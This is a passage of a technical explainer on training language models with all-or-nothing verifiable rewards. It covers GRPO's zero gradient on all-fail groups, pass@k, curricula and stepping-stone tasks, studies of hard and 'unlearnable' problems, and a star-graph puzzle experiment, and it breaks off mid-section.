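# Learning from all-or-nothing rewards: hard problems and stepping-stone tasks in language-model reinforcement learning

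## Why all-or-nothing rewards stall learning on hard problems

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and then changes in a way that should earn it more reward in future. Developers of large language models use these methods after a model has learned to predict text, mainly in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. The check usually gives a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it became popular through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

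Binary rewards are easy to compute, but they fail on problems the model almost never solves. When every attempt scores 0, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. One remedy is to train on stepping stones, which are easier intermediate tasks that make the hard problem learnable. Researchers published many versions of this idea in 2025 and 2026. For each version, it matters whether the model got better at hard problems it had never trained on or only solved more of its training data.

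### How training with binary rewards works

In each training step, the model receives a problem, such as a competition question with a known numerical answer, and writes several complete attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts for one problem in one step form a group. They differ because the model draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one or, for a coding problem, runs the code against tests. It assigns a reward of 1 to a correct rollout and 0 to an incorrect one. Before the next step, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct rollouts more likely.

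*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes text generation as a chain of decisions. Each token (a word or fragment of a word) is one action, and the reward typically stays at 0 until the text is complete. A rollout that gets nine reasoning steps right and the tenth wrong therefore earns the same reward as one with no correct steps.

The adjustment follows the policy gradient. A policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions, which here is the language model itself. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces rollout y on problem x, the gradient ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. In the online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert explains the update as this direction multiplied by a score for how good the outcome was. A positive score makes the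 rollout more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

In most current work that score is an advantage: the rollout's reward minus the average reward of its group. The idea comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second neural network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's own average as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards rᵢ and average reward r̄, the advantage of rollout i and the reward gradient for the problem are

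Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

g = (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

Suppose three out of eight rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.375, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. If only one rollout is correct, the advantages are +0.875 and −0.125. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem.

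The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, the corrected version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), leaves this division out. The division makes a rare success change the parameters more. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and about 2.65 with it. According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the divided advantage grows as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the model's success rate on the problem, so it becomes very large as p approaches 0. Neither version helps if the group contains no successes.

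### The all-fail group

In an all-fail group every reward is 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. Every term of the sum for g is then 0, and the reward gradient is exactly zero, no matter how long the rollouts were or how close some of them came to succeeding. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show that the version with the division also gives a zero gradient, because the numerator is 0 and a small constant keeps the denominator above zero. A group in which every rollout succeeds has zero advantages too, but the model has little left to learn from that problem.

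Many implementations add a second term to the update to keep the model close to a reference copy of itself. This term can still change the parameters when every answer in a group is wrong. But it doesn't depend on whether any answer was right, so it cannot help the model learn to solve the problem.

The model learns nothing from eight wrong answers, not even to avoid them, because the advantage compares each rollout only with the others in its group. If all eight rollouts make the same mistake, there is no better one to compare them with. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the wrong approach they share therefore receives no penalty.

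A common response is to discard such groups. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, drops problems on which the rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples other problems until the batch is full. This makes better use of each update but doesn't help with the hard problems, which drop out of the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter biases training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more rollouts for the harder problems instead.

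### How the signal fades as problems get harder

If rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance that the group is mixed, and so carries any signal, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table lists this chance for three common group sizes and the average number of rollouts needed for one success (1/p).

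| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Rollouts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 99.7% | nearly 100% | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 1,000 |

GRPO therefore learns most reliably from problems of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) gives a working rule that at success rates between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups should contain both successes and failures, a figure that corresponds to groups of eight. Below that range, the share of such groups falls steeply. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 rollouts per group, every rollout fails in 0.33% of groups at a success rate of 0.3, 2.8% at 0.2 and 18.5% at 0.1.

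More rollouts help, but harder problems need many more of them. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the group size needed to keep the share of signal-free groups below a fixed level grows as 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on the problem. Keeping that share under 5% takes 299 rollouts per problem at p = 0.01 and, by the same formula, about 3,000 at p = 0.001. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that sampling until a group contains both a success and a failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average. That is three rollouts for a problem the model solves half the time and 1,000 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

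Sampling is only part of the difficulty. Binary-reward training tries to increase p itself, averaged over the training problems, and even the exact gradient of p, with no sampling error, is small when p is small. This follows from the identity

∇p = p · ∇log p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that ∇log p is the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the successful rollouts only. It points toward making correct solutions more likely, and there is no general reason for it to be small on hard problems. The factor p in ∇p = p ∇log p makes the gradient small on these problems. If ∇log p is about equally large for two problems, the gradient for the one with p = 0.001 is about 300 times smaller than for the one with p = 0.3. A larger group of rollouts makes the estimate of this gradient less noisy but leaves its average size almost unchanged.

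Tajwar and colleagues separated the two difficulties in an image-classification test, where they could compute the ideal update exactly. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave a reward of 1 for the right label. Ordinary policy-gradient training made no meaningful progress from its low starting success rate, even with 1,024 rollouts per image. Their alternative divides the update by the group's success rate, which cancels most of the factor p, and its results improved steadily as the number of rollouts rose. So part of the stall comes from the small weight that ordinary training gives to rare successes. The alternative still produces a zero update for a group with no successes, which is the normal case when a language model faces a very hard problem.

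Penalising failure does not solve this problem either. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) subtracts 0.5 from every advantage in an all-fail group, to push the model away from what it has just tried. Averaged over failed rollouts, ∇log π(y | x) equals −∇p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The penalty therefore raises p on average, but the average update is proportional to ∇p, the same tiny quantity as before, and the rest of each update is noise. The penalty may stop a model from repeating itself, but it gives almost no information about where the correct solution lies.

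### Pass@k and what counts as hard

The standard measure for rare successes is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts is correct. For a single problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and the chance of an all-fail group is 1 − pass@G. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n rollouts, with n at least k, count the number c that are correct, and compute the share of all possible selections of k rollouts that contain at least one correct rollout. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the formula for this share as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that using the measured accuracy in the simpler formula above underestimates pass@k on average. With one correct rollout in 16, the simpler formula gives a pass@8 of 40%,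 while the unbiased formula gives 50%.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k at large k helps distinguish two kinds of improvement. If pass@1 rises and pass@k does not, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* reported this pattern early on, finding that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's answers but not pass@k. If pass@k at large k also rises, the model can now solve some problems within k attempts that it previously could not.

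A hard problem here is one that the base model fails in every one of a stated number of rollouts. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study, though it may have had earlier reinforcement learning. The number of rollouts matters because eight failures out of eight are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 31%, while for 256 failures out of 256 the upper limit is 1.2%. Cai and colleagues use up to 256 rollouts and grade every problem by how many the model needs before its first success. Problems that it does not solve in 256 form their top category, "Beyond".

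When a model rarely solves a problem, it is also easy to mistake luck for learning. A base model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. If an experimenter collects problems that the model failed eight times, trains on them and tests again, the model will solve some of them even if the training did nothing. The experimenter can check for this by running the untrained base model again on the same problems and comparing its new results with the trained model's.

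### A worked example

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, and the answer is correct only if all ten steps are. The model then succeeds one time in 1,024 (0.5^10), and fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. On a three-step version of the task, it succeeds one time in eight (0.5^3), and about 66% of groups contain both successes and failures.

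If every step in both versions uses the same skill, a single number q can describe the chance of getting any step right. The three-step task then has success rate q^3 and the ten-step task q^10. At q = 0.5, the exact gradient with respect to q is 3q^2 = 0.75 for the short task and 10q^9 ≈ 0.02 for the long one. A small increase in q therefore raises the short task's success rate about 38 times as much as the long task's, so the short task gives a stronger training signal for the skill that the long task needs. The next table shows what happens to both tasks as q rises through training on the short one alone.

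| Chance of getting a step right | Three-step task solved | Ten-step task solved | Mixed groups on the ten-step task (G = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% | 97% |

Once the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the ten-step task about 35% of the time without having trained on it. Training directly on the ten-step task becomes practical long before that, because 60% of its groups already provide a training signal when the model solves half of the short tasks.

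Practice on the short task helps only if the hard problem requires the same skill. Suppose that only three of the ten steps resemble the short task. Raising the success rate on those three to 0.9 brings the overall rate to 0.9^3 × 0.5^7, or about one in 176. That is nearly six times better than before, but most groups of eight attempts would still contain no success. If none of the steps resembles the short task, the rate stays at one in 1,024 however well the model does on the stepping stone. The example also simplifies real reasoning, in which a model can notice an error and go back, and some steps are much harder than others. Practice at routine steps would help little with a problem that depends on one unusual idea.

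### Origins in earlier reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the same difficulty, known as hard exploration, long before language models. The standard example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To collect the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by way of a pole and a raised platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder. The player earns no points before collecting the key. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) classified the game as hard to explore, with sparse rewards. DQN, the DeepMind program that had learned many other Atari games, still scored 0 after 200 million frames of play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

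Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, explained the failure with the same multiplication as in the worked example. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of getting through each obstacle, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. To solve this, they recorded one successful game and started the program just before the end of the recording, where a short sequence of actions was enough to succeed. Whenever at least 20% of attempts from that point matched the recorded score, they moved the starting point further back. The program eventually played from the opening screen and scored 74,500, against 71,500 for the demonstration.

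This is a curriculum, a rule for which difficulty the program trains on and when. Salimans and Chen analysed it on a toy problem, a walk along a cliff with N positions and one safe move at each. A beginner starting from the first position needs on the order of 2^N random steps to reach the reward. Starting near the end and moving the start back reduces this to the order of N². For ten positions, that means roughly 100 steps instead of 1,024. Unlike the ten-step task above, the cliff walk has no shared skill, so practice at one position does not help at another. The method still works because the program practises every position in turn. A stepping stone can therefore work by teaching a skill that carries over or by leading the model through each part of one problem, but only the first gives reason to expect better results on new problems.

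When Salimans and Chen made the game's controls unreliable by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time, their trained player's average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. Human players also do worse under these conditions, though Salimans and Chen report informally that the drop is smaller.

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already started training near the goal, without a demonstration. It took random actions from states close to the goal to find slightly more distant ones, relying on the strong signal that even an all-or-nothing reward gives from nearby. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the approach back to Asada and colleagues, who called it "learning from easy missions". According to the survey, reverse curriculum generation kept only starting points whose expected reward lay between a minimum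 and a maximum, similar to the medium band where GRPO works best. *Go-Explore* (2019) instead kept an archive of the places it had reached and returned to them to explore further. It reached an average score of 43,763 on *Montezuma's Revenge* with no demonstration and no built-in knowledge of the game.

The term "stepping stones" comes from evolutionary computation, which improves programs by variation and selection. It began there as a criticism of training directly on the objective. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) summarises the argument that an objective often penalises the intermediate steps that lead to it, because those steps do not resemble it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, add that nobody knows the useful steps in advance. Their system invents obstacle courses for a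 simulated walker and periodically tries the solution to one course on the others. Work on language models mostly uses the idea more narrowly. A person or procedure picks a task because it is easier than the hard problem and seems related to it, and experiments must then determine whether training on that task helps with the hard problem.

### Kinds of stepping stone

Five kinds recur in the work on language models:

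- Easier instances of the same type of task, such as a smaller puzzle or a shorter calculation.
- Partial solutions. The model sees the hard problem together with a hint or the first part of a worked solution (a guided version of the problem) and has to finish it. This is the closest relative of starting near the goal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* treats the length of the given part as a dial: the more of the solution the model receives, the more often it succeeds, so a controller can aim for a chosen success rate.
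- Simplified versions of one particular hard problem, for example with smaller numbers or fewer conditions.
- Sub-problems, which are pieces of the hard problem that have answers of their own. Liu and colleagues also pay for the pieces directly: an attempt that fails overall earns a fraction of the reward for each sub-task it completes. The reward is then no longer binary, and an all-fail group can carry signal if its rollouts got different distances.
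- Self-written problems, which the model or a copy of it makes up for its own training. In the system of Liu and colleagues, part of the problem-writer's reward is 1 − |2p̂ − 1|, where p̂ is the measured success rate of the solver. It is largest when the solver succeeds half the time.

Stepping-stone tasks differ in what they leave the model to practise. If a guided version supplies the first seven steps of a ten-step solution, the model practises only the last three. That may be enough when all the steps are alike. But when the hard part is seeing how to begin, the hint gives away what the model most needed to learn, and the original problem can remain as hard as it was.

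### Four tests for a stepping-stone experiment

A rising training curve can mean several things, and the published figures often cover only some of them. Four measurements tell them apart:

1. The solve rate on the stepping stones. If the model does not learn the easier tasks, there is nothing to carry over. High scores here are necessary and prove little else.
2. The solve rate on the unaided training problems. This shows whether success survives once the hint or simplification is gone. A model can pass by learning the answers to those particular problems, especially if it meets them many times.
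3. The solve rate on held-out problems of like difficulty, which the experimenters keep out of training and use only for testing. "Like difficulty" means that the base model fails them as consistently as it failed the hard training problems. An improvement on an ordinary benchmark does not settle the matter, because it may come entirely from questions the model already solved some of the time.
4. The result against a control with equal compute and data. Further training of any kind may help, so the comparison is with a model that received the same amount of training without the stepping stones.

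Transfer is improvement on one set of problems that comes from training on another. Interference occurs when training on one set slows progress on another. A mixture of easy and hard problems may produce both at once. The held-out test measures whether the model improved at hard problems in general, and the control shows whether the stepping stones caused the improvement.

Fair controls are hard to arrange because they must match the full method in both compute and data. The compute should include every rollout, including those used to write, grade and filter the easier tasks. If guided versions of a task draw on worked solutions, the control should use the same solutions in another way, for instance by training the model to reproduce them before reinforcement learning begins. Otherwise, a gain may come from the extra information rather than the gradual approach. In 2019, Wang and colleagues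 ran two controls for their obstacle courses. They trained some walkers from scratch directly on the hardest courses, and others on a series of courses that grew steadily more like the hardest ones. Both controls fell short on many of the courses that the full system had solved. The second control matters more here because it separates the effect of particular stepping stones from the effect of increasing the difficulty slowly.

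## Training on the hard problems alone

Any stepping-stone method has to do better than training directly on the hard problems and relying on occasional lucky successes. Ordinary training runs already do a version of this, since their training sets mix problems the model can solve with problems it cannot. Average accuracy usually rises in these runs, but it may not reflect what happens on the hardest problems.

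### The Matthew Effect

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, examined a run of this kind on Olmo 3 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model trained on a general set of mathematics problems, and Noukhovitch used AIME 2025, 30 questions from a demanding American school competition, only as a test. The model's average accuracy on these questions rose during training.

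Noukhovitch then split the questions by the base model's accuracy. The hard questions were those it had failed in all 32 rollouts. The rest fell into two equal groups, medium and easy, with starting accuracies of 3.8% and 22.7%. Most of the improvement came from the easy questions, which the model solved only sometimes at first and most of the time by the end. It still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 rollouts. Noukhovitch calls this gap the Matthew Effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more, and proposes a training method called Never Give Up to counter it.

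Luck in the initial sorting does not explain the result. A question that the model answers correctly 3.8% of the time has a 29% chance of producing 32 failures in a row, so the hard group probably contains a few questions that belong in the medium one. Those questions should have made the hard group appear to improve, but it barely did. The limit on answer length is not an obvious explanation either. The run allowed about 16,000 tokens per answer, up from 12,000 in an earlier version, and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists that change among the main reasons for the better results. Still, the sample is small, with only 30 questions divided among the groups.

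Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 20 on every question, a question that starts at 22.7% rises to 85%, one at 3.8% rises to 44%, and one at 0.1% reaches only 2%. At a 2% success rate, the model still fails 32 times in a row about half the time. The hard questions may therefore have gained more than the test could detect, and a Matthew Effect can appear even if training multiplies the odds equally on every question.

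Other experiments found losses on the hardest problems, which would not happen if training helped every question equally. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning to solve some training problems made correct solutions to others less likely. In its experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, GRPO steadily lowered pass@k at large k. *RLVR vs. Distillation* finds that accuracy rises on easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), plain GRPO left pass@1024 unchanged from the base model. The losses are a form of interference from the easier problems, which produce most of the training signal.

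### Removing the easy problems

If easier problems dominate training, an obvious response is to leave them out. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, as part of a wider argument about why models improve slowly on hard problems. Primacy bias is a learner's tendency to rely too heavily on what it learned first, which for a language model is whatever its original training covered well. Noukhovitch also relates the Matthew Effect to this bias, with some reservations.

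Nguyen and colleagues first built a small experiment in which they could control the original training. They taught a network to classify images, in a task such as recognising handwritten digits, but showed it some classes far more often than others. The i-th most common class appeared with probability

pᵢ ∝ i^(−β)

In one setting β was 1.2, which makes the most common of the ten classes about 16 times as frequent as the rarest. Training then continued with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right label. One version of this second stage used mostly common classes, another used mostly rare ones, and a third used all classes equally.

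Pass@k on test images fell during training on mostly common classes or an equal mixture. With mostly rare classes, it rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. It did not decline in a network that began the second stage with random parameters, which suggests that the original training caused the decline. The more uneven the original training had been, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes and the fewer of its parameters changed.

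To explain this, Nguyen and colleagues use the idea of lazy training. A network trains lazily if its output f stays close to a straight-line approximation around its starting parameters θ₀:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

In this regime the network keeps its existing internal features and mostly changes how much weight each one gets. It quickly improves on problems that suit those features, but a problem that needs new ones may require much longer training. Nguyen and colleagues compared this approximation with language models trained by reinforcement learning and found a close match and little change in the features. That shows the models stayed near their starting point. It is weaker evidence that a lack of new features limits progress on the hard mathematics problems, because nobody controlled what those models had learned earlier.

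The test of hard-only training used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, and MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. After 512 steps on hard problems alone, pass@128 rose on problems the model initially did not solve. Plain reinforcement learning can therefore make some progress on such problems without stepping stones.

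A model may still be unreliable after its pass@128 rises. If the success rate on a problem goes from 0.1% to 1%, pass@128 jumps from 12% to 72%, yet the model still gets the answer wrong 99 times in 100. Training only on hard problems also made the model forget how to solve some of the easy ones. This makes overall scores hard to interpret, because a model can gain on the hardest problems and lose on the easiest, so its average pass@k stays level or falls.

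Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this trade-off explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. On unfamiliar tasks the model has little to forget, so gains on unsolved problems show up in the total. In mathematics and programming, which the original training covered heavily, forgetting can cancel out those gains. *ProRL* reports an expansion after training models for an unusually long time on varied tasks, with regular resets of the reference copy that keeps a model from drifting too far. The trained models outperformed their base models at many values of k, including on tasks where the base models failed no matter how many attempts they had. This result supports long, varied training more than training on hard problems alone.

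Training only on hard problems also requires some initial successes. Notes on *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration* describe problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 rollouts, where even a bonus for less predictable word choices did not get training started. When the model does improve on its hard training problems, the gains may not carry over to other problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), repeated practice raised the solve rate on 60 hard training problems from 10% to 28%, but performance on held-out problems did not improve.

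### When correct rollouts do not help

The main obstacle discussed so far is the shortage of successful rollouts. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied what happens when successes do occur. They used problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10% of rollouts, a looser standard than failure in every rollout. They called a problem unlearnable if the model received at least one reward for it during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 rollouts afterwards.

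Chen and colleagues trained three small models: Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easier levels of MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the harder levels, and Qwen2.5-3B on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model three times from the same starting point. They counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed, and as unrewarded if any run never produced a correct rollout for it. The table gives each category as a share of the problems that started below 10%.

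| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | Unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because some problems changed category between runs. Of the problems that received rewards and stayed in the same category across runs, the model failed to learn roughly half.

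The unlearnable problems stayed behind even when Chen and colleagues gave every problem the same mixture in each update, one correct rollout and seven wrong ones. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that these problems still had too few correct rollouts. To get this mixture, they sampled 32 rollouts per problem, kept eight, and reused a stored correct rollout when the new sample contained none. This slowed progress on the learnable problems, which would otherwise have had more successes. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 rollouts each did not close the gap either, and neither did supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce another model's correct solutions.

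The evidence gave little support to another possible explanation, that the safeguards in GRPO were suppressing the useful updates. One safeguard, called clipping, limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, and another term keeps the model close to its reference copy. Both could weaken the effect of a correct solution to which the model gives a very low probability. But the correct rollouts for unlearnable problems were about as probable as those for other problems, and clipping affected all groups to a similar degree. Neither loosening the clipping limit nor removing the reference term made a difference.

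Chen and colleagues then looked at the direction in which each problem pushes the model. For 100 problems from each group, they drew 1,000 rollouts from the base model, kept the correct ones and averaged their gradients. They compared the average gradients gₐ and g_b of two problems by their cosine similarity:

cos(gₐ, g_b) = (gₐ · g_b) / (‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖)

A value near 1 means training on either problem would change the parameters in nearly the same way, so a small update for one should also help the other. A value near 0 means the update does little for the other problem, and a negative value means it does harm. The easy problems had very similar gradients. The unlearnable problems' gradients resembled neither one another nor those of other groups, and this was still true halfway through training.

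This helps explain why extra rewards achieved so little. If the gradients of 100 problems all point in the same direction, each problem benefits from the updates for the other 99. A problem with an unrelated gradient gains little from training on the others, even if they are equally difficult, and its own gradient is only a small part of every update.

Another reason may be that, in rollouts on unlearnable problems, the model often reached the right answer through incoherent or mistaken steps. For example, two errors may cancel out, or a guess may happen to be right. A binary reward reinforces this reasoning as much as a sound solution, even though repeating it may produce a different answer next time. A reward is then not enough for the model to learn, because the rewarded text contains no method it can reuse. Chen and colleagues also noticed that with much longer training, the reward on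 some unlearnable problems rose suddenly while accuracy on separate test problems fell, as one would expect if the model had memorised the answers.

The study has mixed implications for stepping stones. Extra variants of the training data and a curriculum did little to improve gradient similarity or the quality of reasoning on unlearnable problems. Extensive mid-training, a further stage of large-scale training before reinforcement learning, made the gradients of difficult problems more similar to those of other problems. For some problems, then, the model may need to acquire knowledge before reinforcement learning can help. But the study tested individual remedies only on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the three-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger models may have fewer gaps in their knowledge.

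### How far the label "hard" can be trusted

All of these studies sort problems using a limited number of rollouts. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) revisited the unlearnability result in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* to test how much this sorting matters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each step.

Average reward rose even on the problems that Chen and colleagues had called unlearnable, by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for the learnable group and 0.380 for the easy one. That is a little over a third of the learnable group's rate, so "slow to learn" describes these problems better than "unlearnable". The gap between the groups remained even though the new runs limited answers to 1,024 tokens during training, compared with 5,120 in the original code. The exact speeds may depend on that limit.

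The membership of the slow group was much less certain. Chakma and colleagues began with 292 problems that the base model solved in at most 10% of 128 rollouts. The original selection rule discards a problem if even one run produces no reward for it. When they extended this rule from three runs to five, it selected 74 problems. An otherwise identical rule, which discards a problem only if all five runs produce no reward, selected 228. Applied to one run at a time, the selection gave between 145 and 150 problems.

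Adding more runs makes the original rule less dependable. The rule requires a problem to fall below the threshold in every run, which favours problems the model very rarely solves. But it also discards any problem that goes unrewarded in even one run, and those same problems are the most likely to be discarded this way. With enough runs, almost no problems would be left. The rule also discarded many problems that the model could solve. Of 218 removed as unrewarded, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 rollouts.

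Random sampling causes most of the remaining disagreement. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both of two sets divided by the number in either. Sorting the problems twice with the same model and 32 rollouts per problem gave a similarity of 0.80. Sorting them with separately trained models gave 0.75, only slightly lower. With eight to 16 rollouts per problem, the similarity was only 0.63 to 0.73. At 0.63, two sets of 100 "hard" problems would have about 77 in common. Chakma and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem.

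The number of correct rollouts also affects the gradient evidence. A difficult problem produces few of them, so its average gradient contains more random noise, which makes gradients look less alike. Suppose two problems have the same true gradient, and the noise in a single rollout's gradient has ten times the squared length of that true gradient. The measured cosine similarity would be about 0.86 with 60 correct rollouts per problem and about 0.29 with four.

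Chakma and colleagues initially measured 2.3 times as much similarity among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. The ratio fell to 1.5 when they used the same number of correct rollouts for each problem. Part of the original difference therefore came from how they measured similarity, but a substantial difference remains, and its cause is unclear.

The token limit can change the label too, because an answer that the software cuts off counts as wrong. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens for evaluation, the sets of difficult problems changed no more than when they reran the same test. Only 9.6% of answers had reached the shorter limit, so few could benefit from the longer one. The limit mattered far more on the hard training problems in *What Outcome RL Buys*. The base model solved 24% of them at least once in 64 rollouts, and 44% when it could write up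 to about 16,000 tokens. Many of those problems had looked impossible for the model partly because its answers were cut off.

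## A graph-search puzzle learned with the help of easier puzzles

A model can fail a mathematics problem because it lacks some knowledge or because the software cut off its answer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of missing rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge and that a program can generate at any size. A small language model learned nothing from large puzzles alone, and three methods designed for scarce rewards did not help. The model learned the large puzzles when Prakash and Buvanesh added medium-sized ones to the training set, but not when they added very easy ones.

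### The star-graph task

A star graph has a central node with several branches, each of which is a simple chain of nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections between nodes, called edges. It also receives a starting node, which is always the centre, and a destination, which is always the end of a branch. It has to write out the path between them. One small example has these edges:

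81,252  97,124  285,182  97,285  97,81  124,199

The start is 97 and the destination is 252. Drawn out, the graph looks like this:

```
           ┌── 124 ── 199
97 (start) ┼── 285 ── 182
           └── 81 ─── 252 (destination)
```

Only the correct path, 97, 81, 252, earns the reward.

This is a three-by-three graph, meaning that it has three branches and each path has three nodes, counting the centre. The hard task used ten-by-ten graphs, which have 90 edges, nine of them on the correct path.

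You can solve any star graph by starting at the destination and following the edges back to the centre, because only one path leads away from the destination. For this reason, Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), found that models learned it far more easily when they wrote the path backwards. In the normal order, the model must choose a branch first, and the edges at the centre don't show which one is right. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained to write the path directly did no better than chance, even on graphs with two branches of length five. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can check the branches one at a time.

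Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, with five rollouts per problem and up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Each run lasted at most 1,000 iterations or 24 hours. When the model trained on ten-by-ten graphs alone, no rollout earned a reward.

To fail this often, the model must have made mistakes while following branches, as well as choosing the wrong ones. A model that picked one of the ten branches at random and followed it without a mistake would be right 10% of the time, and 41% of its groups of five would contain a success. Even on three-by-three graphs, the model's success rate started at about 20%, below the 33% that a random choice of branch would give.

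### Four methods that stayed at zero

Dr. GRPO, the plain method in this experiment, was bound to fail because no group contained a successful rollout. The other three methods are designed to extract more information from each rollout.

*VinePPO* (2024) estimates which parts of a rollout mattered. It cuts the rollout into steps, and at each cut the model writes several new continuations. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer is the estimated value V at that point. The advantage of a step is the change in value from before the step to after it:

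Aᵢ = V(after step i) − V(before step i)

If the model enters the right branch, its continuations should succeed more often than before, so that step earns a positive advantage even if the original rollout goes wrong later. But this requires at least one continuation to succeed. On the ten-by-ten graphs none did, so every value and every advantage was 0. Prakash and Buvanesh started with three continuations per cut and then tried more, without success. Their published code, rl4reasoning's *RL Reasoning baselines*, places the cuts at the three tokens where the model was least certain what to write next.

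Progress rewards, a method by Setlur and colleagues, use a separate helper model to write the continuations. Each step in a rollout receives the weight

A + α · [V_h(after the step) − V_h(before the step)]

where A is the ordinary advantage of the whole rollout, V_h is the helper's success rate and α was 5. The standard helper is the base model with four tries at each continuation. On this task it never succeeded either, so the extra term was also 0.

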